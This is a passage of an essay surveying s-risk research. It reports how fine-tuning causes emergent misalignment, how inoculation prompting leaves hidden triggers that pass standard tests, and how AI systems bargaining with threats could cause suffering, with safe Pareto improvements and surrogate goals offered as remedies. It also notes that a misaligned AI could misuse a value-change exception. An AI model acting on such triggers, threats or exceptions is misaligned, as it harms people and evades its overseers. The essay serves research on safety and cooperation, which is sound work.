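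Even harmless training data can cause emergent misalignment. Woodruff (2025), in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes in areas such as music and architecture. The model then gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time on average, and further tests traced the effect to the unpopularity of the tastes. This may happen partly because a model can become bad in general more easily than it can learn one bad habit. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that models can learn the narrow task alone, but that the general solution is more stable and more efficient. It also reports that surveyed experts failed to predict emergent misalignment.

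Small details of training can therefore change a model's behaviour far outside the training tasks, which supports the view that AI character depends on decisions made now. The experiments give much less evidence about whether an AI would have a lasting wish to cause suffering. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as "diffuse" and "non-goal-directed", and in their earlier work the same models sometimes behaved well. A model that praises Nazis in one answer and gives reckless medical advice in another could just be imitating a stock villain. To cause an agential s-risk, an AI would have to keep a preference for suffering through further training and pursue it consistently once it had power. A few chat questions cannot test for that, and Betley and colleagues caution that their evaluations may not predict harm in practice. CLR has looked more directly at training conditions that might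 make models spiteful, but it had not published that work by the time of its 2025 review.

CLR also led the development of a remedy called inoculation prompting. The trainer adds an instruction to the training examples that openly asks for the unwanted trait, then removes the instruction when the model is deployed. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with training examples written in Spanish, all in capital letters. When each example came with an instruction to always speak Spanish, the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English. The instruction already accounted for the Spanish, so training put less pressure on the model to change its general behavior. The same mechanism could explain why requesting insecure code for a computer security class prevented misalignment.

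Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Conditional misalignment* that misalignment can still return when a prompt resembles the training examples. Models trained on the classroom version of the insecure code became misaligned again when the prompt mentioned an educational purpose. In models trained with inoculation prompting, even a harmless instruction similar in form to the one used in training could set off the bad behaviour, as could one with the opposite meaning. Training on the model's own outputs or including written reasoning reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

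Diluting the bad data with good data also concealed the problem. GPT-4o trained on a mixture that was 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in standard tests. When the researchers told it to format its answers like Python code, the rate rose to 25%. A developer relying on the standard tests would have concluded that the model was safe. This is a failure of implementation robustness, because the intervention improves the test results much more than the model's behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues still think the remedies may be worth using, since they also reduce misbehaviour when the triggers are present.

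CLR has since tried to close this gap. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) add the special instruction only to examples that might be harmful, and train on clearly safe examples under varied ordinary prompts. Unwanted behaviour under similar prompts then fell to the level of a model trained on clean data. The method requires developers to know that some of their examples are safe, though 5% was enough when the researchers repeated those examples often. Another CLR method, from *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), replaces the instruction with a removable add-on to the model. It leaves fewer hidden triggers, but no version was best at both keeping wanted traits and suppressing unwanted ones.

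### Changing values

DiGiovanni thinks an s-risk can occur only if those who hold most of the power in the long-term future care too little about preventing it. The guide's broad interventions start from this condition. If it is right, promoting suffering-focused ethics would help against all s-risks, including unforeseen ones. The condition is a little too simple, because powerful agents who care about suffering might still fail to cooperate or misjudge the effects of their actions, though they would at least try to avoid the harm.

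DiGiovanni warns that such advocacy can turn into a zero-sum contest. If one group lobbies governments against space exploration and another lobbies for it, their efforts may cancel out, and both would have done better to compromise. Similarly, promoting suffering-focused views may provoke others to promote opposing ones. DiGiovanni recommends presenting neglected arguments and thought experiments that open-minded people would welcome whatever they ended up believing.

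Advocacy could also spread the wrong version of the view. Someone who comes to think that only suffering matters may try to reduce it as much as possible and do something drastic and counterproductive based on a poor model of the world. So DiGiovanni wants advocates to promote caution along with concern for suffering.

Moral circle expansion means persuading people to care about more kinds of beings, such as farmed animals, wild animals and digital minds. It addresses the indifference behind incidental and natural s-risks, but it could increase suffering even if it succeeds. People who come to value these beings may want to create more of them, and some of the new beings could lead miserable lives. Near misses would also become worse, because an AI trained to care about many kinds of minds would have more potential victims if its training went wrong.

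In *How can we reduce s-risks?* (2021), Baumann adds that controversial campaigns could provoke a lasting backlash. He still favours expanding the moral circle, but carefully and together with suffering-focused ethics, which gives people a reason not to create miserable beings. He also doubts that the campaigns that help animals most today are the best for preventing s-risks.

### Institutions and later decision-makers

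Political reform depends less on persuading people of a moral view. If parties compromise more, even a minority that cares about less powerful beings could win protections that prevent a large share of incidental and natural s-risks. Baumann's suggestions for reducing polarisation include voting reform, public service broadcasting and citizens' assemblies. He also proposes research into how laws against threats and extortion could apply to nations, companies and new kinds of agents, though he concedes that the rule of law might break down in the most extreme scenarios.

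International cooperation could slow the technological races that make conflict more likely. But DiGiovanni thinks institutional work is most useful if no lock-in is imminent or if nobody can prevent one. Given the AI forecasts of November 2026, the first condition is less likely to hold, and changing a voting system can easily take longer than the few years left under those forecasts.

Coordination between AI laboratories could produce results sooner. In a race, a developer has little reason to take precautions that matter only in unlikely worst cases and don't improve a product's ordinary performance. Agreements and shared norms reduce the pressure to skip those precautions. They may also prevent laboratories from separately training AI systems with incompatible standards for a fair bargain. But a small group of laboratories acting together would be a more attractive target for anyone who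 wanted to seize control of AI, so coordination makes internal checks on power more important.

The guide's remaining option is to equip later generations, who will have more information than we do but less time to act on it. DiGiovanni suggests writing detailed accounts of the factors that make s-risks more likely, studying subjects such as game theory, history and machine learning, and promoting norms of cooperation so that the effort lasts. Baumann thinks this capacity building may be the most important thing to do now. He warns against simply recruiting as many people as possible and stresses building a stable movement with healthy norms and better ideas. DiGiovanni's later argument from unawareness also applies to this work.

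Some research could change which interventions look good. For example, DiGiovanni proposes studying how likely extraterrestrial civilisations are to settle space and how compassionate they might be. If they would care less about suffering than our descendants would, settling space first could prevent some s-risks. But settlement could also create a danger by bringing our descendants into conflict with them.

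## Preventing destructive conflict between AI systems

DiGiovanni calls technical research on cooperation between AI systems an "arguably more robust" way to reduce s-risks than alignment work. Researchers in this field, known as Cooperative AI, look for the causes of failed cooperation and for ways to remove those causes by changing how AI systems are designed or used.

Powerful AI systems with different goals could cause enormous suffering even if none of them had a malicious persona. An AI that cannot get its way may threaten something its rival cares about. If that includes sentient beings, the AI can threaten to make them suffer, and it may carry out the threat if the rival refuses to give in.

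DiGiovanni does not explain why this work is more robust, beyond listing ways alignment could backfire. One plausible reason is that teaching AI systems to bargain does not require teaching them human values, so it adds less to the risk of a near miss. Few people work on the problem, even fewer than on alignment. But peace between AI systems is not enough to prevent s-risks. Two AIs that disregard digital minds could divide a galaxy peacefully and fill it with suffering digital workers.

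### How rational agents end up fighting

Both sides lose something by fighting, so there is usually a deal that both would prefer. Suppose two sides dispute territory worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 20 by fighting. Each expects to gain 30 from war, so both would prefer any division that gives each more than 30. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states fight anyway. DiGiovanni thinks Fearon's explanations would apply to superhuman AIs as far as they behave like the rational players of game theory.

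Private information is one cause of conflict. If one side secretly has an 80% chance of winning, it expects to gain 60 from war and will reject an offer of 50. It can say so, but a weaker side would say the same, so the other side may dismiss the claim as a bluff. AI systems might avoid this by letting each other inspect the evidence for claims that humans would have to take on trust.

Another cause of conflict is that the sides cannot commit to keeping a deal. A state may reject a good deal today because it expects a growing rival to break it later. AI systems might solve this with credible commitments, which are binding promises or threats that the other party can verify. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player instead submits a program that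 can read the other's code. If both submit "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, otherwise defect", neither gains by switching to a different program, because the other player's program would then defect. Game theorists call this a program equilibrium.

Credible commitments can also cause conflict. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which CLR published in April 2026, describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in their demands before seeing the other's, for a total of 120%. An AI could wait to see its rival's demand, or promise to back down if the demands clash, but a rival that knew this would demand more. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) adds that an AI might refuse to receive information, to show its rival that an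 early high demand will not influence it, and that the rival might do the same.

AIs that want a fair deal can also clash over what is fair. One might have learned to divide gains equally and another to maximise the total, so each sees the other's proposal as an attempt to take too much. The guide cites work by Julian Stastny and colleagues (2021) on this problem. Inspection and binding promises would not solve it, since both AIs may be honest about their demands and committed to them.

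The guide also recommends research on evidential cooperation in large worlds, which concerns agents that make decisions in similar ways. DiGiovanni argues that cooperating does not necessarily expose such an agent to exploitation, because its own choice to cooperate is evidence that the others are cooperating too.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) must leave no party worse off, whatever strategies the parties started with. For example, two countries about to fight over territory could avoid the destruction of war by holding a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting the territory as fighting would.

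DiGiovanni considers SPIs unusually robust because the parties do not have to agree on what is fair and can keep their original demands. Training an AI to demand less could make it easier to exploit, while training it to demand more could make conflict more likely. An SPI avoids both risks, as long as expecting to use it doesn't change anyone's demands.

Caspar Oesterheld proposed one kind of SPI, the surrogate goal, while working at CLR in 2016, and Baumann published the idea in 2017, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) developed the more general theory in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*.

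*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) explains surrogate goals with a business dispute. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob's AI agent withdraws from a market. Bob can instruct the agent to care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 as about preventing the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead and is just as likely to get what she wants. If the agent refuses and she carries out this threat, Bob loses nothing.

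This works only if Alice believes the agent will respond to both threats in the same way. If it gave in less often to threats of burning money, she would go back to threatening advertisements. Even if it responds identically, she has no reason to switch, so CLR's version makes the agent care slightly more about the surrogate goal.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested four ways of giving language models a surrogate goal, using 101 scenarios that paired an ordinary threat with a surrogate one. In their three-step method, the model detects a surrogate threat, translates it into the ordinary threat, and then responds to the translation alone in a separate conversation, so it can't be influenced by knowing that the original threat was harmless. This method and fine-tuning (further training on examples) reproduced the responses to ordinary threats about equally well, and both did far better than a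 simple prompt. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. The fine-tuning used GPT-3.5, which is now far out of date. The agents could only give in or refuse, and the experiment did not test whether a real opponent would trust the surrogate goal.

Another kind of SPI uses renegotiation. Each side keeps its original strategy but adds a fallback, which it uses if their demands clash and the other side has a fallback too. The forum edition of the agenda, *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026), gives an example in an appendix. One party demands half of the influence over a future superintelligence's values, while the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation, they make the same demands but fall back on trying to seize power without the device. That struggle would still be dangerous, so an SPI can make a conflict less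 bad without making the outcome good.

### Whether agents would accept one

An SPI can give the parties a reason to demand more. Suppose two AIs are dividing 100 units and each can demand either 60 or 40. If both demand 60, they fight and each ends up with −100. An SPI keeps the demands but replaces the fight with an outcome that gives each AI 40. That is 140 more than each would get from the fight, and as much as it would have received by demanding only 40.

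Now suppose one AI thinks the other will demand 60 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 40. Demanding 40 is worth 40 in either case. Without the SPI, demanding 60 is worth 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × (−100) = 12, so the AI demands 40. With the SPI, demanding 60 is worth 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 40 = 54, so it demands 60, much as insurance can make drivers less careful. If the other AI also demands 60, it now receives 40 instead of the 60 it would have received without the SPI, so it may refuse to take part.

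Participation independence is meant to address this worry. It requires an AI to make the same demands whether or not the other side participates in the SPI. An AI that demands 60 from participants and 40 from everyone else violates the condition. If the condition holds, participating does not worsen the other side's bargaining position.

But an AI could satisfy the condition by demanding 60 from everyone because it expects most of them to participate. In the example, if it thinks the other AI will participate with probability q, demanding 60 is worth 12 + 42q. That is more than 40 when q exceeds two thirds, so the SPI has still raised the demand. DiGiovanni considers a further condition, foreknowledge independence, which requires an AI to make the same demands it would have made if it had known beforehand that the other side would not participate. This would keep the demand at 40, but it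 is not yet clear whether agents would need this condition to accept an SPI.

Timing could matter because of this condition. If an AI adopts a surrogate goal before deciding on its demands, it has a reason to keep them moderate, because it cares about the threats it may provoke. If it decides on its demands first, it can pass them to a successor with a surrogate goal and avoid the consequences of asking for too much.

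A different approach is to reduce the stakes without changing which choice is best. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, illustrate this with Chicken, a game in which each player wants to dare while the other swerves. The players announce their choices in a "token game" and commit beforehand to actions and payments that depend on what they announce. The payoffs are as follows, with the daring player's first when the choices differ:

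| Choices | Original game | Token game |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| One dares, one swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each payoff in the new game is half the original plus 2.5, so daring is still better only if the other player's chance of daring is below one in six. Neither player has a new reason to dare, and no outcome is worse for either. The extra value comes from an option that gives the first player 8 and the second nothing, which the second player would never choose alone. The players commit to using this option in some cases and sharing the 8.

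When both players dare, a lottery still leads to the original crash with probability 5/12. The players must also be able to make enforceable payments. In experiments on randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing such payments made SPIs substantially more common and more valuable than they were under earlier methods.

### What researchers have proved

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) investigated when self-interested players would choose renegotiation. Each player submits a program that can read the other program's code, choosing the one with the highest expected payoff given the player's own beliefs. Those beliefs may be wrong, so the players can fail to coordinate.

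In one example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting between their principals. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, and the second slot reverses these values. A third slot is worth 1 to each, and not meeting is worth nothing. If each assistant expects the other to give way, each insists on its own principal's favourite and no meeting takes place. With renegotiation, they could fall back on the third slot.

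DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a player never expects to lose by adding renegotiation to its program. But the players may propose different fallbacks, which recreates the original bargaining problem. To address this, each program specifies a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other's program, and a rule selects an outcome from the overlap between the sets.

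The main theorem shows that players have no reason to reject a fallback that guarantees each of them at least its worst payoff from any efficient outcome, meaning one in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. That minimum is 1 in the meeting example and 40 in the example with the two AIs. Intuitively, an AI can offer this fallback without rewarding a rival for bargaining harder. The theorem cannot guarantee more, because the paper also shows that players may fail to improve on the minimum.

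The proof assumes that players submit their programs simultaneously and can verify exactly how each program would respond to any other. It also assumes that players who expect to do equally well with or without renegotiation will allow it, and that players are certain others will not punish them for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni defends this last assumption by arguing that an AI can offer the fallback only to rivals that do not bargain harder, so a rival that did would lose the offer. But a rival might rely on a crude cue, such as whether an AI uses SPIs at all, and bargain harder with all those that do. DiGiovanni also wants to rework the program used in the proof because it offers its fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation. Unpublished work at CLR suggests that the main argument does not need simultaneous commitments, though this still needs checking.

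### The research agenda

The agenda starts from two ways people or early AIs could prevent later AIs from using SPIs. They could destroy the incentives to accept one, for instance by making other commitments first, or make SPIs impossible to carry out. DiGiovanni imagines, for example, developers who forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war killed all humans, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot reach any humans, and thinks it would add little risk of misalignment. Developers may disagree, since a misaligned AI could misuse any exception that lets it change its own values.

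CLR plans to study these problems in three ways:

- Evaluations of current models will look for cases where they recommend hasty commitments, misunderstand SPIs or fail to investigate them before an important decision. CLR also wants to test simple remedies, such as giving models good explanations of SPIs.
- Conceptual research will examine when agents would accept SPIs and what could rule them out. CLR intends to use the results to persuade AI companies to take cheap precautions.
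- Preparation for automated research will include a benchmark of how well models reason about SPIs, and methods for dividing the work between people and AI.

There is still little evidence from current models. The agenda refers to a preliminary example of a failure and reports that, in CLR's experience, models were mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs even with plenty of background material. DiGiovanni's *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (2026) describes a workflow for the evaluations, possible next steps and what should count as an unambiguous failure.

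The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) ran a four-week online course on SPIs in August 2026, partly to find people it might hire for the research, according to its *Summer Update 2026*. The plans for 2027 are provisional, since DiGiovanni is still seeking advice from experts and would not be surprised if the priorities changed.

### Objections to working on SPIs

Some critics think better decision theory would be enough to handle unfair demands. Suppose an AI considers an equal division of 100 units fair, and its rival demands 60. The AI could accept with a probability just below 5/6, so that the rival expects slightly less than 50 and would do better asking for an equal split. This deters only rivals that know about the policy before they commit. A rival that did not expect it may already have locked in its demand, in which case more than one in six such meetings would end without agreement.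 Two AIs with different ideas of fairness could also use this policy against each other. Better decision theory could therefore reduce the number of conflicts, but safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) could still be useful when bargaining fails.

Oesterheld has pointed out a gap in the theoretical justification for SPIs. Even if a surrogate goal is provably better than letting an agent bargain as it normally would, another strategy might be better than both. For instance, Bob might do best by ordering his agent to ignore every threat. DiGiovanni suggests looking for SPIs that improve on any original strategy, which is the aim of the work on renegotiation. The agent could then choose the strategy it considers best and add the SPI to it. This narrows the gap, but the agent still needs reason to believe that adding the SPI will not make others bargain harder.

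Tests on current models may also reveal little about much more capable ones. DiGiovanni concedes this and expects clear failures in perhaps only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts. He still thinks concrete examples would help CLR work with safety teams at AI companies, and that practice would improve later tests. If the results are uninformative, CLR plans to put more effort into the other two parts of the agenda.

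The objection most relevant to the programme's value is that AIs capable of catastrophic conflict should be able to discover SPIs without help. DiGiovanni agrees that they will probably use SPIs by default, but replies that they might not reason carefully about unfamiliar ways of bargaining, and that earlier decisions by people or less capable AIs could already have ruled SPIs out. Even if SPIs remain possible, AIs might adopt them only after a conflict has begun.

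CLR's work could therefore make a difference in only a fairly small share of cases. If, purely for illustration, AIs would use SPIs in 90% of the conflicts where SPIs could help, and CLR's work prevented a tenth of the remaining failures, their use would rise from 90% to 91%. If AIs would use SPIs in 99% of cases anyway, the same work would add only 0.1 percentage points. Either gain could be worthwhile if the conflicts were terrible enough, but a small harmful side effect could cancel it. DiGiovanni recognises this danger and notes that warnings against hasty commitments might delay the commitments that make SPIs possible.
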